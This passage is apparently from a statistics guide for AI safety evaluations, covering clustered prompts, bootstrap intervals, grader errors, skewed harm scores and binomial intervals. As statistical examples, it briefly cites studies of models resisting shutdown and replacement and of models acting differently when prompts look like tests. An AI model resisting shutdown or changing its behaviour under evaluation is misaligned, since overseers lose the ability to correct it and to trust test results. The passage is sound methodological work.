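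Prompts that share most of their text may not be independent observations. In another test, Del Pinal and colleagues measured how often models resist being shut down and replaced. They averaged ten answers to each of 48 prompts and ran a paired t-test on the 48 differences between a "virtuous" model and a subordinate one, which gave a p-value of 8.3 × 10⁻¹². But each prompt combines one of six company settings with one of eight sentences that give the model a goal, so prompts from the same company are mostly identical. A paired t-test on the six company averages gives a p-value of about 0.0008. The virtuous model resisted more often in all six companies, so the finding holds, but the evidence is much weaker than it appeared when all 48 prompts were treated as independent.

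### Resampling whole clusters

The *bootstrap* is another way to estimate uncertainty. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. The analyst has to draw whole clusters of related answers, because drawing individual answers would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

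*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models as defenders against AI-written scams, draws 20 scenario families with replacement 10,000 times. Each draw of a family includes all its variants, and both models in a comparison use the same draws, which keeps their answers paired. According to the paper, its intervals describe variation across the families its researchers constructed and may not hold in real use.

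*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to 200 prompts with eight responses each, averaging within each prompt and then resampling prompts. Some responses contained no final answer to grade, so the average of the 200 prompt averages differs from the harmful share of the pooled final answers. The prompt average weights every prompt equally, while the pooled share gives more weight to prompts with more final answers. An analyst should choose between them before looking at the results.

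Resampling works poorly with few clusters and rare harm. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a bootstrap, resampling 20 items with 84 answers each, to check whether the effect of making a prompt look like a test differed between models. For harmful answers, the p-value was 0.025 with the usual large-sample formula and 0.18 with the bootstrap. In a small fraction of the resamples, harmful answers barely varied, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, noting that the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. That is reasonable evidence about direction, but 20 items are too few to put much trust in either p-value.

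None of these methods works without the individual scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) usually averages within each prompt, but it kept only totals for one measurement, so it had to report a rate calculated from 670 answers with an interval based on 52 prompts.

Rank tests also need care when several scores come from the same conversation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares three OpenAI models over ten-turn conversations with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends the Mann–Whitney test to more than two groups. The paper first averages the scores within each conversation, which leaves 70 observations per model instead of 700.

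### How grader errors distort a comparison

Suppose 1% of a model's 500 answers are harmful, and the grader catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. That adds about ten false flags. The grader reports 15 harmful answers, ten of them false, and the failure rate looks like 3%. In general,

reported rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged.

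As models get safer, the second term comes to dominate. The usual measures of grader quality can fail to show this. In the example, the grader agrees with the truth on 98% of answers. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Real graders can be much less reliable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested Google's Gemma models using a grader with 8 billion parameters. A larger grader confirmed its harmful labels in 74% of the audited cases, and the kappa between the two was only 0.15. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one grader 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by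 an average of 10.8 percentage points across six models.

If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the main effect is a loss of statistical power. With the error rates above, the expected gap between the models shrinks by only 2%, but the false flags make each model's reported rate about 70% noisier.

The greater danger is a grader whose error rate differs between the models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time, but the grader flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 4% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer refusals. The reported rates will be about 3% and 5%. With 500 separate prompts per model, this false gap is about 1.6 standard errors. With 5,000 it is about 5.1, so adding prompts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

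Converting scores to ranks does not protect against false flags, because a false flag moves a harmless answer to the top of the ranking. In the 500-prompt data set, wrongly scoring nine of Model A's 450 harmless answers as 1.0 would raise its mean from 0.01 to 0.028, above Model B's 0.02, and raise the number of prompts on which it scores above zero from 50 to 59.

### Why high agreement is not enough

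Researchers usually check a grader against a small set of human ratings, report the agreement, and run their tests on the grader's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons with no true difference between the groups, using graders with varying bias and noise.

On rating scales such as 1–5, the false-positive rate was highest when the grader's agreement with humans was 0.80 to 0.90 by most measures, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the false-positive rate rose steadily with the correlation between grader and human. On yes/no scores, higher kappa brought fewer false positives, as one would expect, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave a false-positive rate of about 37% in one part of the simulations.

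Better agreement could make matters worse. A likely reason is that agreement measures mostly reflect how well the grader tracks differences between individual answers, so a small bias in favour of one group barely affects them. The test detects that bias more easily when the grader is less noisy. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, and the rate stayed at 5% throughout for graders without bias. But an analyst can't tell from an agreement score alone whether a grader is biased.

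Arawjo also found the problem in real data, using 860 student essays on four topics that trained raters had scored. On a random subset, the average rating from six language models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. A Kruskal–Wallis test for a difference between topics gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the models' ratings, but 0.47 on the human scores for all the essays. The models had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

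### Correcting the scores with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses human labels to correct the result as well as to check the grader. People label a random subset of the answers, and the analyst uses the grader's mistakes on that subset to estimate its mistakes everywhere. For an average, the estimate is

human mean on the subset + *w* × (grader mean on all answers − grader mean on the subset),

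where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate ignores the grader. At 1 it equals the grader's overall mean plus the average gap between human and grader on the subset.

Suppose people label 100 of the 500 answers from the earlier example. In a typical subset, the grader flags three answers and only one is harmful. With *w* = 1, the estimate is 1% + (3% − 3%) = 1%, compared with 3% from the grader alone. But the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the 1.0 from using the 100 human labels alone, because it includes the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on just a few answers. The best weight here is one third, which lowers the standard error to about 0.9. The version Arawjo uses estimates the weight from the data.

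The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and grader scores. With *N*_lab labels among *N* answers, the correction is worth

*N*_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *N*_lab / *N*))

human labels. The grader in the example has a ρ² of 0.33, so its 100 labels do the work of about 135.

Rank tests need an extra step because an answer's rank depends on every other score, so an analyst can't correct ranks one answer at a time. For the Mann–Whitney test, Arawjo corrects the chance that a score from one group is higher than a score from the other. For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the correction applies to averages of pairs of differences. In simulations of nine corrected tests, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% as long as people labelled a random subset. On the student essays, the corrected Kruskal–Wallis test gave a p-value of 0.31, and it was significant in 5% of 300 repeats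 with new random subsets.

For yes/no scores, though, Arawjo validated only two corrected t-tests and left the rank tests to future work because of ties. Harm scores that are mostly zero have nearly as many ties, so less evidence supports using the corrected rank tests on them than on ordinary rating scales.

The human labels have to meet several conditions:

- People label answers chosen at random, not the ones that look interesting or that the grader found difficult.
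- In a paired comparison, they label both models' answers to each chosen prompt.
- Nobody uses these labels to adjust the grader's instructions, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.
- There are at least 30 labels per model. Arawjo's software reports no corrected results below 15.
- ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth about 1.5 times their number when the grader scores many more answers than people do. Below 0.2, the grader is not worth using.

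The people doing the labelling also have to be reliable, since the method treats their scores as the truth.

Thirty labels are too few when harm is as rare as in the 500-answer example. A random sample of 30 would miss all five harmful answers about 73% of the time. It would also miss all ten false flags about 54% of the time, so the grader would appear perfect. When the grader matches every label, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per model, one in each direction, and disclosing them. This keeps the correction from treating the grader as flawless, but it can't reveal how many flags are false.

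Checking all 15 flagged answers by hand would take little work and would show which ones the grader flagged wrongly. It would not find harmful answers that the grader missed, so people would still have to label a random sample of the other 485. The analyst would then have to weight the two groups by their sizes, because the labelled answers would no longer be a simple random sample.

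## When a normal-theory interval for average harm goes wrong

A normal-theory interval for average harm can go wrong when the scores are skewed, even if the prompts are independent and the grader has scored every answer correctly. The interval requires the sample mean to be approximately normally distributed over repeated runs of the evaluation. The scores themselves don't have to be normal, as Lumley, Diehr and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets*.

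Averaging reduces skewness. If single scores have a skewness of γ, the mean of *n* independent scores has a skewness of γ / √*n*. Model B's scores have a skewness of 6.9, so its mean over 500 prompts has a skewness of 0.31, and a histogram of such means would look like a slightly lopsided bell. But a 95% interval depends on the outermost 2.5% at each end of that bell, where slight lopsidedness matters most. Estimating the standard error from the same skewed scores distorts the interval more than the skewness of the mean does.

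### The correction for skewness

The accuracy of the interval depends on the *t statistic*,

*t* = (sample mean − true mean) / standard error.

The interval lies entirely below the true mean when *t* is less than −1.96 and entirely above it when *t* is greater than 1.96. If *t* followed a normal curve, each would happen 2.5% of the time. Politis (2016) points out that the real distribution of *t* can be quite different from the textbook one even when the scores are only moderately non-normal.

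An *Edgeworth expansion* approximates a distribution by a normal curve plus a series of corrections that shrink as *n* grows. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the first correction for the t statistic, which depends only on skewness:

P(*t* ≤ *x*) ≈ Φ(*x*) + (γ / (6√*n*)) × (2*x*² + 1) × φ(*x*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve below *x* and φ(*x*) is the curve's height at *x*. At *x* = −1.96, Φ(*x*) is 0.025, 2*x*² + 1 is 8.68 and φ(*x*) is 0.058. The chance that the interval lies wholly below the true mean is therefore about

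0.025 + 0.085 × γ / √*n*,

and the chance that it lies wholly above is about 0.025 minus the same amount.

Suppose Model B's true failure rate is 2%, so its true mean is 0.02. The correction is 0.085 × 0.31 = 0.026. The interval lies wholly below the true mean about 5.1% of the time, twice as often as it should, and almost never lies wholly above it. The formula actually gives −0.1% for the chance of lying above, which is impossible and a sign that a single correction is becoming inaccurate here.

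The two errors have opposite signs and cancel, so the formula predicts a total coverage of 95%. Hoglund, in *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation*, notes that the error in total coverage is of order 1/*n*, which shrinks much faster than 1/√*n*. A simulation that reports only total coverage can therefore make an interval look fine when nearly all its misses are on one side.

### Checking the correction with exact counts

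Model B's scores are all 0 or 1, so its mean depends only on how many of the 500 answers are harmful. That count follows a *binomial distribution*, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, so an analyst can calculate the chance of each count exactly.

The interval lies wholly below 0.02 when Model B gives five or fewer harmful answers, which happens 6.5% of the time, and wholly above 0.02 when Model B gives 19 or more, which happens 0.7% of the time. Coverage is therefore 92.8%.

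The correction gave 5.1% where the exact answer is 6.5%, mainly because it assumes that scores vary continuously. The number of harmful answers is always whole, so the true chance of a miss changes in jumps. If the interval missed only at four or fewer harmful answers, that chance would be 2.8%. The correction falls between these two values and gets the direction of the error right.

### Why the error makes a model look safer

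Model B gives ten harmful answers in an average run. The table compares that run with one that has five harmful answers and one that has fifteen.

| Harmful answers in 500 | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval | Contains 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.0044 | 0.0013 to 0.0187 | No |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0077 to 0.0323 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.030 | 0.0076 | 0.0150 to 0.0450 | Yes |

The means of the first and last runs are equally far from the true mean, but only the first run's interval misses it. A run with few harmful answers has a low mean and also a small standard deviation, so its interval is centered too low and is too narrow. When a run has many harmful answers, its mean and standard deviation are both high, so the interval is usually wide enough to include the true mean.

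*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* explains that when scores are skewed to the right, the sample mean and standard deviation rise and fall together, and a larger sample doesn't weaken this link. As a result, the t statistic is twice as skewed as the mean, in the opposite direction. If the analyst knew the true standard deviation, the correction would be smaller and have the opposite sign, and Model B's interval would lie above the true mean 3.3% of the time and below it 1.7%. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) derives sample sizes from this known-standard-deviation case, which describes the mean alone, so those sizes don't carry over directly to an interval with an estimated standard error.

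The direction of the error matters if a developer has promised to release a model only when the upper end of its interval is below some limit. With a limit of 0.02, a model whose true average is exactly 0.02 should pass 2.5% of the time, but Model B would pass 6.5% of the time. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi describe the same pattern in earlier simulations of one-sided t-tests. The false-positive rate was too high when the test was for a difference in the direction opposite to the skew, as it is when testing for low harm.

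### Differences between two models

The accuracy of a normal-theory interval for the difference between two models depends on the skewness of the differences, which can be much smaller than the skewness of either model's scores. This happens when the two tails balance because one model's severe failures add large positive differences and the other's add equally large negative ones.

In the earlier example of two versions of Model B, the scores differ on only four prompts, two in each direction. Each version's scores have a skewness of 6.9, but the differences between them have a skewness of 0. Even with so few differences, the interval is tolerably accurate. It excludes zero about 4% of the time when the versions have the same true failure rate and disagree on four prompts on average.

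In the main comparison in the 500-prompt data set, taking differences removes little of the skew. Subtracting Model A's score from Model B's gives 1.0 on ten prompts, −0.1 on fifty and 0 on the other 440. The fifty negative differences do little to offset the ten positive ones, because skewness depends on cubed values and 0.1 cubed is only 0.001. The differences have a skewness of 6.4, barely lower than the 6.9 for Model B's scores.

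The interval for the difference is 0.01 ± 0.0127, or −0.0027 to 0.0227. If the data set reflects the true rates, an interval like this will lie entirely below the true difference about 4.9% of the time and entirely above it about 0.1% of the time. Most of the misses therefore understate how much more harm Model B does.

Pairing can also make the skewness worse. Suppose a developer patches Model B, fixing two of its ten failures and causing no new ones. The scores change on only two prompts, both in the same direction, and the differences have a skewness of −15.7. If the patch fixes two prompts in 500 on average, 13.5% of runs will contain no changed prompts. In those runs, every difference is 0 and so is the standard error, which makes the interval the single point 0. A developer could mistake that for firm evidence that the patch does nothing.

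So an analyst has to calculate the skewness of the differences directly. The differences are most likely to be roughly symmetric when the two models fail about equally often and about equally badly, and least likely to be when one model has a kind of severe failure that the other lacks.

### Small yes/no benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured these failures on simulated benchmarks with yes/no scores. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

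Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller data sets. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate less than 95% of the time. Coverage was still too low when they compared two models, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones. Clustered standard errors did not fix this when there were few related questions.

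The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions is an average over all success rates, most of which are far from 0 and 1. Harm rates are usually close to 0, where the interval's coverage is worst. At Model B's failure rate of 2%, the exact coverage with 100 prompts is about 87%, because 13% of runs contain no harmful answers and produce an interval of zero width. With 500 prompts, coverage rises to 92.8%.

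They also note that the lower end of the interval becomes negative when the observed rate is below 1 / (1 + *n* / 1.96²). For 500 prompts, that threshold is 0.76%, which means three or fewer harmful answers.

Large benchmarks can have this problem too, because evaluators often break the results down by topic. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each sub-task needs its own interval, based on its own number of questions. A safety test with 500 prompts covering 16 kinds of harm averages only about 31 prompts per kind.

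The paper's full title warns against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but Bowyer and colleagues say they chose that vague wording to avoid implying a fixed cut-off. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the context, and they prefer methods that also work for small samples. They accept that normal-theory methods are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but argue that better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. This argument is convincing for yes/no harm scores, because a few hundred prompts can produce just two or three harmful answers.

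### How many prompts are enough

Analysts who want to keep the normal-theory interval need a sample-size rule, and the published rules differ enormously because they tolerate different errors.

The first correction gives a minimum sample size once the analyst sets a limit on the error in each tail. Keeping both tail probabilities between 2% and 3% requires 0.085 × γ / √*n* to be at most 0.005, so the number of prompts, *n*, must be at least 286 × γ². Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of prompts required.

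In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) recommend 355 × γ² observations for each version being compared, with the same limits of 2% and 3%. They apply the rule when the skewness is above 1 or below −1, and they assume that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. They derived the rule from a study of t intervals by Boos and Hughes-Oliver (2000). The rule requires about a quarter more data than the first correction alone.

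One of their examples is revenue per user on Bing, which had a skewness of 17.9, so a normal-theory interval needed about 114,000 users. Capping each user's revenue at $10 a week reduced the skewness to 5.2 and the number of users needed to 9,700. A harm scale that stops at 1 already has such a cap. A lower cap would make the interval more accurate, but it would change the quantity being estimated, because the worst answers would count as less harmful than the grader scored them.

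*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* sets a stricter limit, requiring the interval to miss the true mean on each side between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. This takes about 1,145 × γ² observations, where γ is the skewness. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has a skewness of 2, so the formula gives about 4,600 observations, though in simulations the number needed is closer to 5,000. According to the paper, the familiar advice that 30 observations are enough is not even close to correct.

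Yes/no scores also have a traditional rule, which Lumley and colleagues cite, that the expected numbers of failures and non-failures should both exceed five. The table compares the number of prompts each rule requires.

| Rule | Error it allows | Prompts for Model A | Prompts for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five expected failures | Not stated | Over 50 | Over 250 |
| Kohavi and colleagues | Each tail between 2% and 3% | 2,500 | 16,700 |
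| *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* | Each tail between 2.25% and 2.75% | 8,100 | 53,800 |

Model B satisfies the traditional rule with ten expected failures in 500 prompts, yet its interval falls below the true mean 6.5% of the time. When answers are scored yes/no and failures are rare, γ² is close to 1 divided by the failure rate, so the rule from Kohavi and colleagues requires enough prompts to expect roughly 355 harmful answers. Claude Fable 5 failed two of 300 requests on Anthropic's election test. At that failure rate, the test would need about 52,000 requests to meet Kohavi's rule.

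Lumley and colleagues reach a far more reassuring conclusion from real data. They used annual outpatient costs for 6,918 people in a Washington State health plan. The costs ranged from $0 to $22,452, with a mean of $389 and a skewness of 8.8. They treated these people as the whole population, drew 1,000 samples at each sample size they tested, and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true mean.

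| People in sample | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 65 | 88.5% |
| 129 | 90.5% |
| 324 | 92.4% |
| About 487 | 94.0% |
| About 649 | 94.9% |
| 1,297 | 96.2% |

They conclude that 500 observations are enough even for data this extreme. The rule from Kohavi and colleagues would demand about 27,500.

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of an error. Lumley and colleagues counted misses on both sides together, and they note that errors in the two tails tend to offset each other. With a skewness of 8.8 and 487 people, the first correction predicts that the interval will lie below the true mean 5.9% of the time and almost never above it. That agrees well with their total of 6% misses, but it implies that nearly all the intervals that miss understate the average cost. Their larger samples also included up to 19% of the population. If nobody could appear twice in a sample, the usual standard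 error was slightly too large, which would explain why coverage rose above 95%.

An analyst who only wants to know whether two models differ can reasonably accept total coverage near 95%. But a developer claiming that average harm is below some limit relies only on the upper end of the interval, so the stricter rules apply. All of these rules assume that the analyst knows the skewness, but in practice the analyst estimates it from the sample. When severity varies, a sample that misses the worst answers can make the skewness look much lower than it is.

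### Why testing for normality doesn't help

Some analysts first test whether the scores are normal, then run a t-test if the scores pass, or transform the data or run a rank test if they fail. *Against normality testing* (2023) calls this *two-stage testing* and argues that it makes researchers respond to non-normality exactly when they least need to.

A normality test becomes more powerful with more data. It therefore often misses skewness in small samples, where skewness can make the interval inaccurate, and detects trivial departures from normality in large samples, where they no longer affect the interval for the mean. Lumley and colleagues call formal normality tests "especially undesirable" for this reason.

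With harm scores, a normality test is even less informative. A set of 490 zeros and ten ones is obviously not normally distributed. The test would reject normality at 500 prompts, where Model B's interval is unreliable, and also at 50,000, where it is fairly accurate. With 20 prompts, Model B has a 67% chance of giving no harmful answers. If that happens, all the scores are equal, so the test can't be calculated and the interval has no width.

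Switching to a rank test can also replace a small error with a large one. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a paper on comparing search engines, simulated four non-normal distributions of paired differences with a true mean of zero, using 100,000 samples at each of four sizes from 5 to 5,000. On the asymmetric distribution, the t-test's false-positive rate stayed at about 5%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falsely indicated a nonzero mean far too often, and its error rate rose with sample size. According to the paper, asymmetry is probably the easiest sign of non-normality to notice, so it prompts many researchers to switch to the Wilcoxon test.

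Model B's 92.8% coverage shows that the t-test's good result there doesn't extend to every skewed distribution. *Against normality testing* reports that preliminary normality testing isn't always harmful in simulations, but objects that the test's p-value measures the wrong thing. The ratio γ / √*n* and the number of harmful answers are much better guides to whether the interval will work.

### When harm has no upper limit

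No sample-size rule works for every distribution of scores. Suppose the grader's scale extends to 1,000, and Model B gives an answer scoring 1,000 on one prompt in 10,000. These answers raise its true mean by 0.1, from 0.02 to 0.12. But 95% of 500-prompt runs will contain none of them, and in those runs the analyst will report an interval like 0.0077 to 0.0323 and see nothing in the data to suggest it is wrong. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 5% of the time.

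Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this problem affects every method, including those designed for skewed data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short modern proof. Suppose scores can be arbitrarily large in either direction, and a method's intervals contain the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, for each of these distributions, the intervals also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time, and their average length is infinite.

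The proof works by altering the distribution slightly:

1. Take any distribution of scores and any number *y*.
2. Mix in a tiny chance ε of one enormous score, choosing its size so that the mean becomes exactly *y*.
3. The chance that a sample of *n* scores contains the enormous one is at most *n*ε, so almost every sample looks just as it did before.
4. The method must include *y* at least 95% of the time under the altered distribution, so it must include *y* at least 95% − *n*ε of the time under the original.
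5. Since ε can be as small as you like, the *n*ε disappears.

The same argument applies to tests. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that a test of whether a mean is zero can then have no more power than its false-positive rate. A test with a 5% false-positive rate is therefore no better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time.

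Harm scores can't be negative, so an unseen extreme score can only raise the mean. A useful lower limit for average harm is still possible, but a useful upper limit is impossible unless the analyst adds some restriction, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Safety claims depend on the upper limit. A logarithmic harm scale like the one Abhishek and colleagues used has no maximum score unless the analyst sets one.

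The restriction can be a maximum score or an assumption about how heavy the tail is. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists a known range, a known limit on the variance and conditions on the tail among the usual options. *Can we have it all* (2025) uses limits on the tail to build intervals that are valid at every sample size and match the normal-theory interval in large samples. But an assumption about the tail is hard to defend for harms that nobody has yet observed. A scale from 0 to 1 avoids that assumption, but it fixes in advance how bad the worst answer can be.

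With that scale, Angelopoulos and colleagues use an interval with guaranteed coverage, which extends √(log(2/0.05) / (2*n*)) either side of the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. For 500 prompts this is ±0.061, about five times the normal-theory margin for Model B, though other methods can give narrower intervals. The normal-theory interval has no such guarantee even when scores cannot exceed 1, because for any number of prompts, failures can be rare enough that most runs contain none. If a model gives the worst possible answer to one prompt in 500, the normal-theory 95% interval from 500 prompts contains the true mean only 63% of the time.

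## Intervals and tests for the average that cope with skew

On the 500 shared prompts, Model B's average harm is 0.010 higher than Model A's. The paired t-test divides this gap by its standard error of 0.0065, which gives a t statistic of 1.55 and a p-value of 0.12. The 95% interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.023. The differences have a skewness of 6.4, so when an interval like this misses the true difference, it is nearly always too low. Several methods allow for the skew and still compare average harm, so an analyst who distrusts this interval doesn't have to switch to a rank test.

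### The logit-transformed t interval

The simplest fix for a single model's average is to build the t interval on a different scale:

1. Calculate the mean *m* and its standard error as usual.
2. Convert the mean to log odds, log(*m* / (1 − *m*)). This scale stretches the regions near 0 and 1.
3. Divide the standard error by *m*(1 − *m*) to put it on the same scale.
4. Go 1.96 of these standard errors either side, or slightly more for small samples.
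5. Convert both ends back to the original scale.

On the log-odds scale, Model B's mean of 0.02 becomes −3.89, and its standard error of 0.0063 becomes 0.32. The interval on that scale is −4.52 to −3.26, which converts back to 0.0108 to 0.0368. The normal-theory interval was 0.0077 to 0.0323. The new interval extends further above the mean than below it, and it can't go below 0 or above 1.

The log-odds method barely changes the interval for a small difference between two models. Differences run from −1 to 1, so the analyst first has to add 1 and halve them to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean difference of 0.010 becomes 0.505, near the middle of that scale, where the log-odds curve is almost a straight line. The resulting interval matches the paired t interval to four decimal places.

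### Why taking logs of the scores is different

The logit method averages the scores and then transforms the mean. Analysts faced with skew more often take the logarithm of each score and run a t-test on the results, which compares geometric means instead of averages. Two models can have equal averages but different geometric means. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average as two scores of 0.2, but their geometric mean is 0.17 instead of 0.2.

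Zeros add to the problem because log 0 is undefined, so the analyst has to add a constant to every score before taking logs. This table shows paired t-tests on the logged scores for the 500 prompts, using different constants.

| Constant added before taking logs | t statistic, B minus A | p-value | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs, raw scores | 1.55 | 0.12 | Model B |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.35 | Model B |
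| 0.1 | −1.18 | 0.24 | Model A |
| 0.01 | −3.33 | 0.0009 | Model A |
| 0.001 | −4.18 | 0.00003 | Model A |

A smaller constant widens the gap between a zero and a mild harm, so Model A's fifty mild answers count for more. An analyst can make either model look worse by choosing the constant, and can turn a result that favours Model A into seemingly strong evidence against it.

### Bootstrap intervals

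Statisticians call the bootstrap interval described earlier a *percentile interval* because it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled results. For the mean difference on the 500 prompts, it is about −0.0018 to 0.0235. It extends further above the mean than below it, as it should, because with a long right tail the sample may well contain too few of the worst answers.

However, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* shows that the percentile interval makes only about a third of the correction it needs. Let κ be the skewness divided by 6√*n*, which is 0.048 here. The percentile interval shifts both ends of the normal-theory interval upward by (1.96² − 1)κ = 2.8κ standard errors, while a full correction shifts them by (2 × 1.96² + 1)κ = 8.7κ standard errors. The percentile interval falls short because it reflects the skewness of the sample mean but not the fact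 that the standard error tends to be too small when the sample mean is too low.

Analysts can apply the full shift without resampling, which gives a *skewness-adjusted t interval*. For the 500 prompts, the shift is 0.41 standard errors, or 0.0027, and the interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.0254.

The *BCa* bootstrap (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resamples as the percentile interval but reads off different percentiles. In place of the 97.5th it uses

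Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + 1.96) / (1 − *a*(*z*₀ + 1.96))),

and in place of the 2.5th it uses the same formula with −1.96. Here *z*₀ measures how far the share of resampled means below the observed mean departs from one half, and *a* equals κ. Both are about 0.05 for the 500 prompts, so BCa takes the 4.4th and 98.8th percentiles.

The *studentised* bootstrap, also called the bootstrap t, tackles the standard error directly. For each resample, the analyst calculates

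*t*\* = (resampled mean − observed mean) / standard error of the resample.

On the 500 prompts, the middle 95% of these *t* values runs from about −2.65 to 1.66, instead of the textbook −1.96 to 1.96. The interval then runs from 1.66 standard errors below the observed mean to 2.65 above it. The ends swap because *t* is large and negative when a sample has too few severe answers, and the true mean is then well above the observed one.

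| Method | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|
| Paired t | −0.0027 to 0.0227 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.0018 to 0.0235 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | −0.00003 to 0.0254 |
| BCa bootstrap | −0.0004 to 0.0259 |
| Studentised bootstrap | −0.0007 to 0.0271 |

All five intervals include zero, so none of them shows that Model B does more harm on average. They differ more on how much worse Model B could be.

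Some software also offers a *reverse percentile* or "basic" interval, which is the percentile interval flipped around the observed mean. Here it would run from −0.0035 to 0.0218, with the longer side on the left, which is the wrong direction for harm scores.

In simulations with exponentially distributed data, the ordinary t interval needed nearly 5,000 observations to meet the strict limit in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The percentile bootstrap needed 2,383, the skewness-adjusted t interval 220 and the studentised bootstrap 101. However, harm scores consist mostly of ties, unlike exponential data, which contain none.

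### Rates of harmful answers

When a grader marks answers only as harmful or not, better intervals are available. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate *p* that satisfies

|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The normal-theory interval calculates its standard error from the observed rate, so it becomes very narrow when a run happens to have few failures. The Wilson interval instead tests each candidate rate using the standard error that rate would imply. Model B had ten failures in 500, an observed rate of 2%. Its Wilson interval includes 3.5% because, with the standard error that rate implies, 2% is only 1.8 standard errors away. The interval excludes 1% because that rate implies a smaller standard error, which puts 2% about 2.2 standard errors away.

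The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. For ten observed failures, the 95% interval contains every failure rate at which the probability of ten or more failures and the probability of ten or fewer are both at least 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually somewhat wider than necessary.

The last two columns below show how often each method would miss if Model B's true failure rate were 2%.

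| Interval | 10 failures in 500 | Wholly below the true rate | Wholly above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8% to 3.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.0% to 3.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Logit-t | 1.1% to 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The earlier release rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 2%. Under that rule, switching from the normal interval to the Wilson interval cuts the chance of wrongly passing this model from 6.5% to 1.0%.

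For two models on the same prompts, the *Bonett–Price interval* starts from the prompts on which only one of them fails. It adds 1 to each of the two counts and 2 to the number of prompts, then applies the usual formula for a paired difference. If *p* and *q* are the adjusted shares of prompts on which only Model B and only Model A fail, the interval is

*p* − *q* ± 1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / (*n* + 2)).

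If any score above 0 counts as a failure, *p* is 11/502 and *q* is 51/502. The interval for Model B's failure rate minus Model A's is −11.0 to −5.0 percentage points, so Model A clearly fails more often. With a threshold of 0.5, the only failures are ten from Model B, and the interval is 0.7 to 3.3 points, so Model B clearly fails more often. Neither result conflicts with the uncertain comparison of averages, because the three analyses estimate different quantities.

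The added counts matter most when the models barely differ. In the earlier example of a patched model, the normal interval shrank to the single point 0 in runs with no changed prompts. The Bonett–Price interval for those runs is ±0.55 percentage points.

### When every answer scores zero

When a model scores 0 on all 500 prompts, its t interval has no width, and neither does its bootstrap interval, because every resample contains only zeros. The analyst can still calculate a plausible upper limit for the true failure rate.

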